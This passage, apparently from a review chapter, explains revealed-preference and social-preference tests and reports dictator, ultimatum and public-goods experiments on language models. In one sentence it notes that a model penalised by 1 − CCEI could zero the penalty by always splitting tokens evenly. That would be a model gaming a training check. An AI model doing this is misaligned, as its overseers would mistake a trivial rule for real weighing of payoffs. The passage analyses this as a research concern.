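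The scores don't show whether GPT-3.5 was following a fixed split, but the fitted utility function shows that, on average, it responded to prices. Chen and colleagues estimated a parameter for how readily the chooser shifts points to whoever gets more out of them. An equal split at all prices would put this parameter at 0, and the pooled estimate for GPT-3.5 in the social version was 0.52. In the two-budget example, a chooser with their estimates would keep about 21 of its 60 tokens in budget 1 and about 42 in budget 2.

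The model's consistency depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues restated the prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets unchanged, the mean CCEI in the social version fell from 0.997 to 0.698. It fell to 0.871 when the model had to pick from 11 listed options. People's scores also fell under these changes, but by less.

Chen and colleagues suggest that under unfamiliar wording the model falls back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". That can't fully explain the results for the restated prices, because a strict 50-50 split of the points would have scored 1. The model must have been doing something more erratic. Chen and colleagues declined to estimate preferences under either change because they could not be confident that any sensible utility function fitted the choices. They therefore had a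 welfare weight for the same model under one wording of the prices but not under another.

### Thirty-nine models on moral questions

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, extended the test from money to moral opinions. In October 2024 he asked 39 models to rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the statements were that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk of harm if doing so saves many lives, and that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings.

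Opinions have no prices, so Seror imposed tradeoffs between answers instead. After one unrestricted round, each model completed 160 rounds, picking one of 100 preset sets of five answers in each. All the sets in a round met the same linear condition. For example, the five answers might have to add up to 12, with the first counted twice, so that agreeing more with the first statement meant agreeing less with the others. In other rounds, some or all of the answers were measured by their distance from 5 instead of from 0, which changed the direction of the tradeoff. The method allows for a most preferred answer in the middle of the scale, whereas the usual budget test assumes that more is always better.

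No model came close to satisfying GARP, with CCEIs ranging from 0.17 to 0.42. Seror warns that these figures may understate consistency, because a consistent model whose preferred answer was not among the 100 on offer may have had to pick one that made it look inconsistent. He compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options. A model passed at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of the random choosers scored as high as it did.

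Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5 percent level, two of them also at the 1 percent level. If every model had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5 percent level, so the answers probably have some structure. But passing means only that a model did better than random choice, which is a much weaker result than satisfying GARP.

The list of models that passed also casts doubt on whether this measures moral reasoning. It includes Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that answered 0 to all five statements in the free round. GPT-4o had the same CCEI, 0.333, but did not pass, because the random benchmark differs from model to model. Llama 3.1 405B, hundreds of times larger than Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.231, and 88 percent of the random choosers in its benchmark did better. Several models picked "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to random choice because the options were in random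 order. One Mistral model added a note to an answer, explaining that it was just a random selection.

Seror fitted utility functions to the seven that passed, but acknowledged that their violations of GARP limit what the estimates mean. The fitted ideal answers all lay between 2.2 and 3.06. He interprets this as a neutral moral stance, but these values are also close to 2.5, which is about the average random answers would give in a design that treats both ends of the scale alike.

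GPT-3.5 scored almost 1 on Chen and colleagues' budgets, while the three versions Seror tested scored between 0.27 and 0.29, no better than his random choosers. The tests differ in so many ways (two goods against five, free division against a list of options, payoffs against opinions) that one can't tell which difference matters most. A CCEI therefore means little unless the budgets and random benchmark are reported with it.

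### What inconsistency costs

Contradictory choices matter partly because someone can profit from them. In the two-budget example, the chooser bought each bundle where it cost 60 tokens and turned it down where it cost 45. A trader could buy each bundle at 45 and sell it to the chooser at 60, making 30 tokens on total sales of 120. This is a *money pump*, and economists use the profit as another measure of inconsistency. Andrews notes that, unlike the CCEI, money pump indices are positive exactly when GARP fails. However, they can jump when the choices change only slightly.

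If the chooser is an agent acting for someone, the loss falls on that person. Buchanan and Foster make this point about models that handle other people's money, though some of their results are reassuring. They had twelve models choose among investments described by average return and risk. The models' choices almost never formed a cycle, and the models reliably avoided investments that were worse in both respects. The strength of their preferences did change with an option's position in the list or when a clearly inferior third investment was added. These shifts alter the choice only when two options are nearly tied.

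An agent's beliefs can also be inconsistent in a way that loses it money, which matters whenever the outcome of a choice is uncertain. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, at odds based on the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities fit no single probability distribution. This result is the counterpart of Afriat's theorem for beliefs.

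Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for such bets against 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns on a stock and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 events the next day. In one case, the model put the chance of a small fall at 0.4000 and the chance of a small rise at 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but it put the chance of one or the other at 0.8167. A bettor who buys a one-dollar bet on each part and sells a one-dollar bet on the combination gains 3.3 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, because the payouts cancel out whatever the stock does.

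The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody placed any bets, so these figures measure incoherence, not losses. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

Randomness in the answers explains little of this, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions. A better explanation is that its other answers weren't in the prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. An irrelevant remark in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. The model can evidently produce coherent probabilities, but it doesn't when the questions are asked one at a time, which is how most users ask them.

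No one seems to have tested whether a language model's choices fit both a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. Andrews describes a suitable test, which the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito developed in 2015, but found no study that had run it on a model. A model's choices could pass GARP and its stated probabilities could be coherent, even if those probabilities didn't affect its choices.

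Andrews also proposes using these tests in training, for example by penalising a model by 1 − CCEI on computer-generated budgets. He says this would not improve the model's goals, because an agent can consistently want something terrible. In allocation tasks, the training could also fail in a simpler way, because a model could bring the penalty to zero by splitting the tokens 30/30 every time, without ever weighing anyone's payoff.

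## Classifying tradeoffs from allocation choices

If a chooser's divisions satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, and the next step is to identify it. The two 60-token budgets used above already narrow the candidates considerably. In budget 1, a token is worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed, and budget 2 swaps the two values. The last column adds the ordinary dictator game, in which every token is worth 1 point to whoever gets it.

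| Rule | Budget 1: payoffs (own, other) | Budget 2: payoffs (own, other) | One-for-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | (60, 0) | (120, 0) | (60, 0) |
| Total-maximising | (0, 120) | (120, 0) | any split |
| Equalising | (40, 40) | (40, 40) | (30, 30) |
| Half the tokens each time | (30, 60) | (60, 30) | (30, 30) |

An even split in the one-for-one game fits three of the four rules. Budget 2 can't separate selfish from total-maximising choosers, because keeping everything also produces the largest total when tokens are worth more kept than passed. Each rule produces a different outcome in budget 1, but one choice can't establish a rule. A chooser that passes 20 tokens in budget 1 ends up at (40, 40), which looks like equalising. If it passes 20 again in budget 2, the result is (80, 20), which shows that the equal payoffs in budget 1 were a coincidence.

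The labels in the first column also cover more welfare weights than their names suggest. A system that maximises the simple formula, own payoff + *w* × other party's payoff, passes tokens in budget 1 if *w* is above 0.5 and in budget 2 if *w* is above 2. The selfish row therefore fits any weight below 0.5, including negative ones, and the total-maximising row fits any weight between 0.5 and 2. No value of *w* produces either of the bottom two rows.

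### How 176 students divided tokens

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) reports this kind of test on 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens under eight budgets, or eleven in the last of the five sessions. A point was worth 10 cents. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out to the student and a randomly chosen recipient, so a student who kept tokens could spend the money.

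Both budgets in the table were among the eight. On average, the students passed 19.4 of the 60 tokens in budget 1, 14.6 in the one-for-one game and 12.7 in budget 2. These averages suggest a mild response to the price of giving, but few students behaved like the average.

Most of the students chose consistently. Eighteen violated at least one of the revealed preference conditions, but for nearly all of them, a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation. Only three had a CCEI below 0.95. Random choosers would have violated the conditions 78 percent of the time on eight budgets and 95 percent on eleven.

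Andreoni and Miller then compared each student's choices with the first three rules in the table. Seventy-six students, or 43 percent, followed one of these rules exactly. Andreoni and Miller assigned each remaining student to the rule closest to that student's choices.

| Type | Exact fit | Closest fit | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 | 43 | 47.2% |
| Equalising | 25 | 28.5 | 30.4% |
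| Total-maximising | 11 | 28.5 | 22.4% |

(The halves are a student who was equally close to two rules.)

The ordinary dictator game would have revealed little about the eleven exact total-maximisers. When tokens were worth the same to both parties, six of them kept everything, three split evenly and one gave everything away. The eleventh split six dollars evenly but kept all of a ten-dollar sum. An observer with only those choices would have seen selfishness, fairness and extreme generosity in people who all maximised the total payoff whenever tokens were worth more to one party than to the other.

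### The CES form

More than half of the students fell between the types, and describing them requires a utility function that can do the same. Andreoni and Miller used the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

utility = [*s* × own^*ρ* + (1 − *s*) × other^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *s*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, and *ρ*, which is at most 1, sets how readily the chooser trades one payoff for the other. Three values of *ρ* give familiar rules:

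- At *ρ* = 1 the utility is a weighted sum with a constant welfare weight of (1 − *s*)/*s*. With *s* = 0.5 the chooser maximises the total.
- As *ρ* approaches 0, the utility approaches own^*s* × other^(1 − *s*), known as the Cobb-Douglas form. The chooser keeps a fixed fraction *s* of its tokens at any price, so *s* = 0.5 gives the "half the tokens" row.
- As *ρ* goes to minus infinity, only the smaller of the two payoffs counts (the Leontief form), and the chooser equalises.

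Selfishness is the case *s* = 1. All four rows of the first table are thus special cases of one formula.

Unless *ρ* is 1, a CES chooser has no single welfare weight. At any given payoffs, one more point for the other party is worth

((1 − *s*)/*s*) × (own/other)^(1 − *ρ*)

of the chooser's own points. With *s* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0, this is 9 when the payoffs are (90, 10) and one ninth when they are (10, 90). A researcher who reports one welfare weight for such a chooser has to say at which payoffs it applies.

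To fit the form to data, let *p* be the number of its own points that the chooser gives up for each point the other party gains, so *p* is 0.5 in budget 1 and 2 in budget 2. The best choice is then to keep this fraction of the tokens:

fraction kept = *A* / (*A* + *p*^*r*), where *A* = (*s*/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − *ρ*)) and *r* = −*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

Andreoni and Miller estimated one *A* and one *r* for each of the three groups whose members' choices came close to a type but didn't match it exactly. Putting these estimates into the formula gives the number of tokens, out of 60, that a typical member of each group would keep.

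| Group | *s* | *ρ* | Kept in budget 1 | Kept in budget 2 | The exact type would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near selfish | 0.76 | 0.62 | 52 | 59 | 60 and 60 |
| Near equalising | 0.65 | −0.35 | 39 | 34 | 40 and 20 |
| Near total-maximising | 0.58 | 0.67 | 23 | 55 | 0 and 60 |

The near-total-maximisers fit their label least well, because they kept 23 tokens in budget 1, where passing all 60 would have produced the largest total. The near-equalisers kept almost as many tokens as a true equaliser when the recipient gained a lot for each unit they gave up, but when the recipient gained little, they passed too few tokens to equalise payoffs. The near-selfish group gave a little, and gave more when the recipient gained more from each unit given up.

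### Estimates for individual people

Fitting one function to a whole group assumes that its members share it. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, avoided this by collecting enough choices to estimate a function for each person. An earlier working paper with the same title, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), gives the individual results. In the experiment, 76 Berkeley undergraduates each saw 50 randomly drawn budgets as lines on a screen and clicked on the division they wanted.

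Staying perfectly consistent is much harder with 50 budgets. Only eight students had no GARP violations, and all eight kept everything every time, which is an easy rule to follow without mistakes. Still, 54 of the 76 students had a CCEI above 0.90, a level that only 12 of 25,000 simulated random choosers reached.

Fisman and colleagues fitted the CES form to the choices of 45 students, leaving out those who kept nearly everything and those whose CCEI was below 0.80. Two students came close to purely maximising the total payoff, and two to purely equalising payoffs. Another 22 had a *ρ* between 0.1 and 0.9, so they kept fewer tokens when giving was cheap, as someone who cares about the total would. Fourteen had a clearly negative *ρ* and kept more tokens when giving was cheap, which narrows the gap between payoffs.

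The remaining five had a *ρ* near zero. One of them, subject 40, kept about half the tokens at every price (*ρ* = −0.01, *s* = 0.51) and had a CCEI of 0.998. As with the script that always prints "30", this consistency doesn't show that the student weighed the payoffs.

The two parameters also have to be read together. Subjects 30 and 46 both had an *s* of 0.66, but subject 30 had a *ρ* of 0.43 and subject 46 had a *ρ* of −5.37. At one-for-one prices, the formula predicts that subject 30 would keep 76 percent of the tokens and subject 46 would keep 53 percent. Comparing *s* across people or models as a measure of selfishness is therefore misleading unless *ρ* is about the same.

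### Being ahead and being behind

In the CES form, the welfare weight changes smoothly as payoffs change. Two other popular forms use one weight when the chooser's payoff is higher than the other party's and a different weight when it is lower.

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed inequality aversion to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but often not in bargaining between two people. For two people, their utility function is

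utility = own − *β* × (own − other) when ahead

utility = own − *α* × (other − own) when behind

where *β* is at least 0 and below 1, and *α* is at least as large as *β*. The last condition means that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Suppose such a chooser divides 100 dollars one-for-one and keeps *x*, which is at least 50. It is ahead by 2*x* − 100, so its utility is

*x* − *β*(2*x* − 100) = (1 − 2*β*)*x* + 100*β*

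If *β* is below one half, utility rises with *x* and the chooser keeps everything. If *β* is above one half, utility falls with *x* and the chooser gives until the payoffs are equal. It never gives more, because another dollar would lower its own payoff and leave it with less than the recipient. When *β* is exactly one half, every *x* from 50 to 100 gives the same utility.

An even split therefore implies that *β* is at least 0.5, if the form is right. The model produces gifts of 0 and 50, the two peaks in human giving, but a gift of 20 fits it only if the giver is exactly indifferent or makes a mistake. Varying the price of giving narrows the range for *β*. When each dollar given up brings the other party *m* dollars, the gap shrinks by 1 + *m* dollars, so giving is worthwhile if *β* exceeds 1/(1 + *m*). The threshold is one third in budget 1 and two thirds in budget 2. These choices don't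 measure *α*, because on ordinary budgets the chooser can always avoid falling behind.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences*, used a more flexible form and collected 1,697 decisions from 467 participants in 29 games. Leaving out their adjustment for how the other player has behaved, it is

utility = (1 − *q*) × own + *q* × other

where *q* takes one value when the chooser is ahead and another when it is behind. The welfare weight is *w* = *q*/(1 − *q*), so a *q* of one half means that both parties count equally. Fehr and Schmidt's function is the special case in which *q* is *β* when ahead and −*α* when behind. Their chooser is thus generous to people with less and puts a negative welfare weight on people with more.

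| Preference | *q* when ahead | *q* when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Inequality-averse | positive | negative |
| Social welfare | positive | positive, but no larger than when ahead |
| Competitive | negative | negative, and no closer to 0 than when ahead |

A single choice can rule out a whole row. Suppose a dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave 700. An inequality-averse dictator values the first option at 600 − 200*β* and the second at 300 − 400*α*. The second is better only if *β* is greater than 1.5 + 2*α*, which is impossible because *β* is below 1. So a dictator who takes the 300 is not inequality-averse in Fehr and Schmidt's sense. They would have to put a positive weight on the payoff of someone who is already ahead of them.

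A researcher can also test the menus on language models by assigning a model a motive and checking whether its choices reveal it. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) told models to care only about equity, efficiency or their own interest in games from Charness and Rabin, and the models chose accordingly. This shows that the games can be used to distinguish these motives, though the choices are not evidence of the models' own preferences.

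### The social value orientation angle

Social psychologists often summarise the same kind of choice as an angle. The chooser picks from several menus of payoffs, usually centred on 50 points for each party, and the researcher averages what it took for itself and what it gave. The social value orientation angle is

angle = arctan[(mean other payoff − 50) / (mean own payoff − 50)]

If the options lie on a circle of radius 50 around (50, 50), a chooser that maximises own + *w* × other, where *w* is the welfare weight, takes the point whose angle, measured from the centre, has a tangent of *w*. A selfish chooser (*w* = 0) takes (100, 50), an angle of 0 degrees. A weight of 0.5 gives about 27 degrees, a weight of 1 gives 45 degrees, and a negative weight gives a negative angle.

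The angle makes it easy to compare many choosers because it puts spite, selfishness and generosity on one scale, but it discards what can be learned from how much a chooser must give up to benefit the other. The point at 45 degrees, about (85, 85), has the largest total on the circle and equal payoffs. Choosers who maximise the total and choosers who want equal payoffs both pick it, so telling them apart requires further menus in which the option with the largest total has unequal payoffs.

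### Spite

A spiteful chooser has a negative welfare weight and would give up some of its own payoff to make the other party worse off. Ordinary budgets can't distinguish it from a selfish chooser, because the worst either can do to the other party is pass nothing, and both do. For budgets 1 and 2, the predictions at *w* = 0 and *w* = −0.5 are identical. To detect spite, the menu has to let the chooser harm the other party without enriching itself.

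Andreoni and Miller built such menus for the 34 students in their last session. They fixed how many tokens each party would get and let the student choose the value of every token, from 0 to 10 cents. In one case the student held 10 tokens and the other party held 130. At 10 cents a token, the student would earn $1 and the other party $13. At 6 cents, the student would earn $0.60 and the other party $7.80. Lowering the value therefore cost the student money and the other party 13 times as much.

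Eight of the 34 students lowered the value at least once. About 71 percent of the cuts came in the two menus where the student was behind, which looks more like a dislike of being behind than a general wish to do harm. Under the simple formula, each cent of token value is worth 10 + 130*w* to the student in the example, so anyone with a weight below about −0.08 should cut the value to zero. Only one student did. The others stopped at intermediate values, which a constant negative weight can't explain. For four of the eight, no utility function with the usual convex shape could fit all their choices, even if it allowed for jealousy.

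In *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) used step-shaped menus that let a chooser lower the other party's payoff without lowering its own. Suppose the chooser can have any payoffs up to (80, 20) or any payoffs up to (30, 70), with its own payoff listed first. If it takes 80 points for itself, it can still set the other party's payoff anywhere from 0 to 20. A purely selfish chooser is indifferent within that range, one with even a slight concern for the other party takes (80, 20), and a spiteful one takes (80, 0).

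Fifty-eight people made 50 such choices each. After dropping five who often wasted points that would have benefited both sides, Fisman and colleagues could classify 43 of the remaining 53 cleanly:

| Behaviour | People |
|---|---|
| Maximised own payoff, then the other party's | 26 |
| Maximised own payoff, with no pattern in the other party's | 7 |
| Maximised own payoff and left the other party nothing | 3 |
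| Gave up own points when the other party gained enough | 7 |

The first three groups would probably all have counted as selfish on Andreoni and Miller's budgets. Most of these 36 people were not indifferent to the other party, but they would not give up their own points to help. In the largest group, the smallest sacrifice each person refused was between 0.07 and 0.33 of a point for each point the other party would have gained, so under the simple formula each person's welfare weight was positive but below that person's figure. Only three people were consistently spiteful.

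Step-shaped menus would be especially useful for language models, because they also test whether a model's own payoff affects its choices. In the example, a chooser that leaves the other party 20 points can take anything from 0 to 80 for itself. A model with no use for points has no reason to take the full 80 unless the prompt tells it to collect them. If a model doesn't reliably take the full 80, its welfare weight is undefined, even if its choices look generous.

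Such a model may still favor some ways of dividing points between people over others. *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism* describes an experiment with three-person dictator games, which separate the tradeoff between oneself and others from the tradeoff between one recipient and another. The second tradeoff doesn't depend on the chooser wanting anything for itself. It may also be the more relevant one for an AI system that allocates resources among people.

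### What a type depends on

A type describes choices from particular menus. A student who kept everything in Andreoni and Miller's eight-budget sessions refused to give even at a price of one third of a point per point given, so *w* was at most one third under the simple formula. Andreoni and Miller acknowledge that someone they call perfectly selfish might give if the range of prices were wider. A language model's answers cost very little to collect, so researchers have little excuse for testing one on a narrow range of prices.

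The recipient and the setting also matter. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 percent on average at one-for-one prices. Andreoni and Miller mention two double-blind experiments, which had stricter anonymity, where average giving was only 9.2 and 15 percent. The same person could plausibly be classified as an equaliser under one procedure and selfish under the other, so any report of a type should state who the recipient was and who could see the choice.

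The same choices can receive different labels depending on the assumed form. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser with a *β* of 0.5 equalises payoffs at (40, 40) in budget 1, where the threshold is one third, and keeps everything in budget 2, where the threshold is two thirds, for payoffs of (120, 0). It keeps 40 and 60 tokens, which is 20 tokens in total from the selfish rule and 40 from each of Andreoni and Miller's other two types. Classifying it by the closest type on these two budgets therefore labels it near selfish, although it substantially dislikes being ahead and gave up a third of its tokens in budget 1 to equalise payoffs.

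Types can still be useful for predicting group averages. Andreoni and Miller mixed their exact and near types in the observed proportions and predicted average giving in several other laboratories' dictator games fairly well. For an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, the mix implied a cooperation rate between 6 and 22 percent, and the actual rate was 20 percent. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group average, but with a single deployed model there is no group to average over.

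Several forms can also fit the same choices perfectly. A chooser that takes (40, 40) in both budgets may care only about the smaller payoff, or it may be inequality-averse with a *β* above two thirds. More choices from those two budgets cannot distinguish these possibilities. A choice between (40, 40) and (40, 60) can help, because a chooser that cares only about the smaller payoff is indifferent between them, while an inequality-averse one would choose (40, 40), denying the other party 20 points without gaining any itself.

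## What allocation experiments find in language models

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, ran one of the earliest dictator games with language models. Before testing whether the models would give anything away, they checked that the models took a payoff for themselves when doing so involved no trade-off, a precaution that many later dictator games skip. The payoff was tokens, the units in which OpenAI bills for its services, and the experimenters promised to actually buy them.

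One experiment tested four of OpenAI's models in December 2022. The most capable, text-davinci-003, took the maximum in 92 percent of trials. To do so, it had to write the largest number allowed under one wording and 0 under the other, so it couldn't succeed in both by repeating the same number from the prompt. The three weaker models took the maximum in only 16 to 19 percent of trials, so their dictator game results are hard to interpret.

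In the dictator game, text-davinci-003 gave a median of 32 to 36 percent of its tokens to other OpenAI models, 24 percent to an unnamed charity and 22 percent to the human experimenter. Johnson and Obradovich compare the extra generosity towards other models to altruism among kin. The difference may instead arise because the prompts changed how the tokens would be used as well as who received them. Tokens shared with another model still paid for OpenAI's services, whereas the experimenter kept the cash value of tokens shared with him.

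Horton and colleagues first tested GPT-3, in 2023, and have since tested newer models. The finding described earlier, that models follow assigned motives, comes from six Charness–Rabin games, which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model each played 100 times per motive. The models rarely departed from the assigned motive, but DeepSeek and Llama, when told to care only about fairness, did not pick the most equal option in a game where that option was spiteful.

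Because the models reliably follow the motives they are assigned, a researcher can imitate people's choices by combining models with different motives. The best mixtures were 51 to 56 percent self-interested and 37 to 49 percent efficient (maximizing only the total payoff), with at most 10 percent inequality-averse. In a different set of games, these mixtures had roughly half the prediction error of the same models without an assigned motive. These results don't show how a model chooses when nobody assigns it a motive.

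### Even splits and their exceptions

Cook and colleagues studied that question with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B rejects the offer, A keeps the whole pot, so a purely self-interested A would offer nothing. The researchers collected 120 answers per model and found that varying the size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

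They also varied the model's role. It advised Player A, played Player A after reading a description of the two players, or was addressed directly as a participant. The table gives the average offer as a percentage of the pot, calculated from their regressions for prompts that did not ask for a reason.

| Model | Advising Player A | Acting as Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
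| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |

Only the bottom three models offer about half in every role, so Cook and colleagues' summary that most models split evenly fits the middle column but not the whole table. Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models advise someone else to offer almost nothing, but offer about half when they act as Player A. They can evidently work out which offer pays best, so a failure to understand the game doesn't explain their generosity.

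In a variant called the pie game, Player B chooses which of the two shares to take, so even a selfish Player A should divide the pot equally. Gemma 3 offered about half in this game, so it doesn't simply output zero regardless of the rules.

Cook and colleagues also fitted the Fehr–Schmidt form and concluded that most of the models dislike inequality more than people typically do. Their estimates of *β*, the dislike of being ahead, range from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the models, compared with about 0.4 for people. (Their paper swaps *α* and *β*.) The estimate for Maverick was 0.17, and Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied.

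The comparison with people is less reliable than it appears from these numbers. With this utility function, utility rises with the share offered at a rate of 2*β* − 1 up to half and falls at a rate of 1 + 2*α* above it. In a logit choice model, the predicted offers depend only on the ratio of each rate to the noise parameter *λ*. The offers can therefore determine (2*β* − 1)/*λ* and (1 + 2*α*)/*λ*, but not *α*, *β* and *λ* separately. For Phi 4, the reported values are *β* = 1.48 and *α* = 1.82, but *β* = 0.99 and *α* = 0.66 predict exactly the same offers if *λ* is halved.

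An even split still requires a *β* of at least one half, which is above the human figure, but how far above is unknown. A value above 1 would mean that a model would destroy its own money to narrow a gap, and the experiment did not give models that option. The price of giving was also fixed, so the even split may not come from inequality aversion at all.

In other experiments, models also give away around half of the endowment, though they differ widely. Einwiller and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to an even split across ten neutral rewordings and when the amount or unit changed, including to litres of water and kilograms of rice. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away most of the endowment. Gemini became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous.

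The system prompt, the instructions developers place before a conversation, also affected how much models gave. One-line prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference to most models. The long system prompt written for DeepSeek's assistant made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. How much Gemini gives in an experiment therefore depends partly on text that ordinary users never see.

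According to the Russian news site Rambler, a team at the Higher School of Economics in Perm tested ten models from the United States, China and Russia in the dictator game, including a version in which the dictator could take as well as give. In the ordinary game, the models gave 41 to 68 percent more than people. People give 28 to 30 percent of the sum on average, so the models gave roughly 40 to 50 percent. When the models could also take from the other player, they did so 29 percent less often than people, and they took smaller amounts.

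In the taking version, giving nothing is no longer the most selfish choice, so the models' restraint there suggests that their generosity isn't just a habit of answering "half". The ranking of models is less dependable. Qwen was among the most generous in Perm, but the small Qwen 2.5 model was the most self-interested of the eight that Einwiller and colleagues tested.

### Rejection, stakes and the other player

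In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, so a player may be generous only to avoid rejection. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play both sides of this game for sums from 10 to 10,000 dollars. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept. The figures below are average percentages of the sum.

| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted |
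|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Every model offered more than it would have demanded. Some of the excess may be meant to keep a fussier opponent from rejecting the offer, a risk that often appears in the models' explanations. But people typically reject only offers below about 20 percent, so that risk can hardly justify giving away more than half. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training makes models too polite. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

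The model's role affected its offers here too. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent when it played for itself against another AI for 10 dollars, but about 20 percent when it advised a human. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the small Llama also offered less when advising a human, though Gemma's and Mistral's offers barely changed. A model's generosity when playing for itself may not carry over to bargaining for a client, so tests of that should put the model in the adviser's role.

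The models show no common tendency to favour humans or AIs. DeepSeek offered humans 27 percentage points more than it offered AIs, while Gemma offered humans 24 points less. The effect of larger sums also varied by model. Each tenfold increase lowered the share offered by 13 points for the small Llama, raised it by 6 for Gemma and did not change it for GPT-5 mini.

The other player can reject an offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, so comparing a model's offers in the two games gives a rough measure of how much of an offer is meant to avoid rejection. A chooser trying to avoid rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison for ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, asking each one 150 times per condition. GPT-3.5 Turbo,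 GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 generally offered more in the ultimatum game. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more in the dictator game.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the second group fails to distinguish the two games. But a model that ignored the difference would give the same amount in both, so something in the prompts must be shifting the group's answers in the opposite direction from a strategic player's. Prudence can't explain why these five models are generous as dictators, and it doesn't explain their ultimatum offers well either.

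### Reasoning models and games with mutual gains

Some results look much less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts, which work through a problem at length before answering. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, in which a player either cooperates or keeps what it has. Each model played each game 100 times.

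| Model | Share given as dictator (%) | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma (%) | Cooperated in public goods game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32 | 96 | 93 |

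o1 gives away 42 percent as a dictator, which is surprising given the results in the last column. Do the two results conflict?

DeepSeek V3's choices in the dictator game and the public goods game conflict under the simple formula, own payoff + *w* × others' payoffs. As a dictator, it gave away 49 percent, and giving away half requires a *w* of 1. In the public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their endowment into a common pool, which is doubled and split equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and gives the other three $1.50 in total, so contributing is worthwhile if *w* is above one third, whatever the others do. A model with a *w* of 1 should therefore always contribute, but DeepSeek V3 did so only 23 percent of the time.

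Inequality aversion can reconcile the two. Suppose four players start with 100 points each and three of them contribute. If the fourth also contributes, everyone ends with 200. If it keeps its points, it ends with 250 and the others with 150 each. When the gaps are averaged over the other players, keeping is worth 250 − 100*β*, so contributing is better if *β* is above one half. But if nobody else contributes, a lone contributor ends with 50 and the others with 150 each, while keeping leaves all four with 100, so the same player keeps its points.

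A model with a single utility function can split money evenly in the dictator game and contribute nothing in the public goods game if it expects the other players to contribute little. Contributions in the public goods game depend on both that expectation and the model's concern for others, so the game can't replace the dictator game as a test of generosity. Asking the models what they expected the other players to do would have helped separate these two influences.

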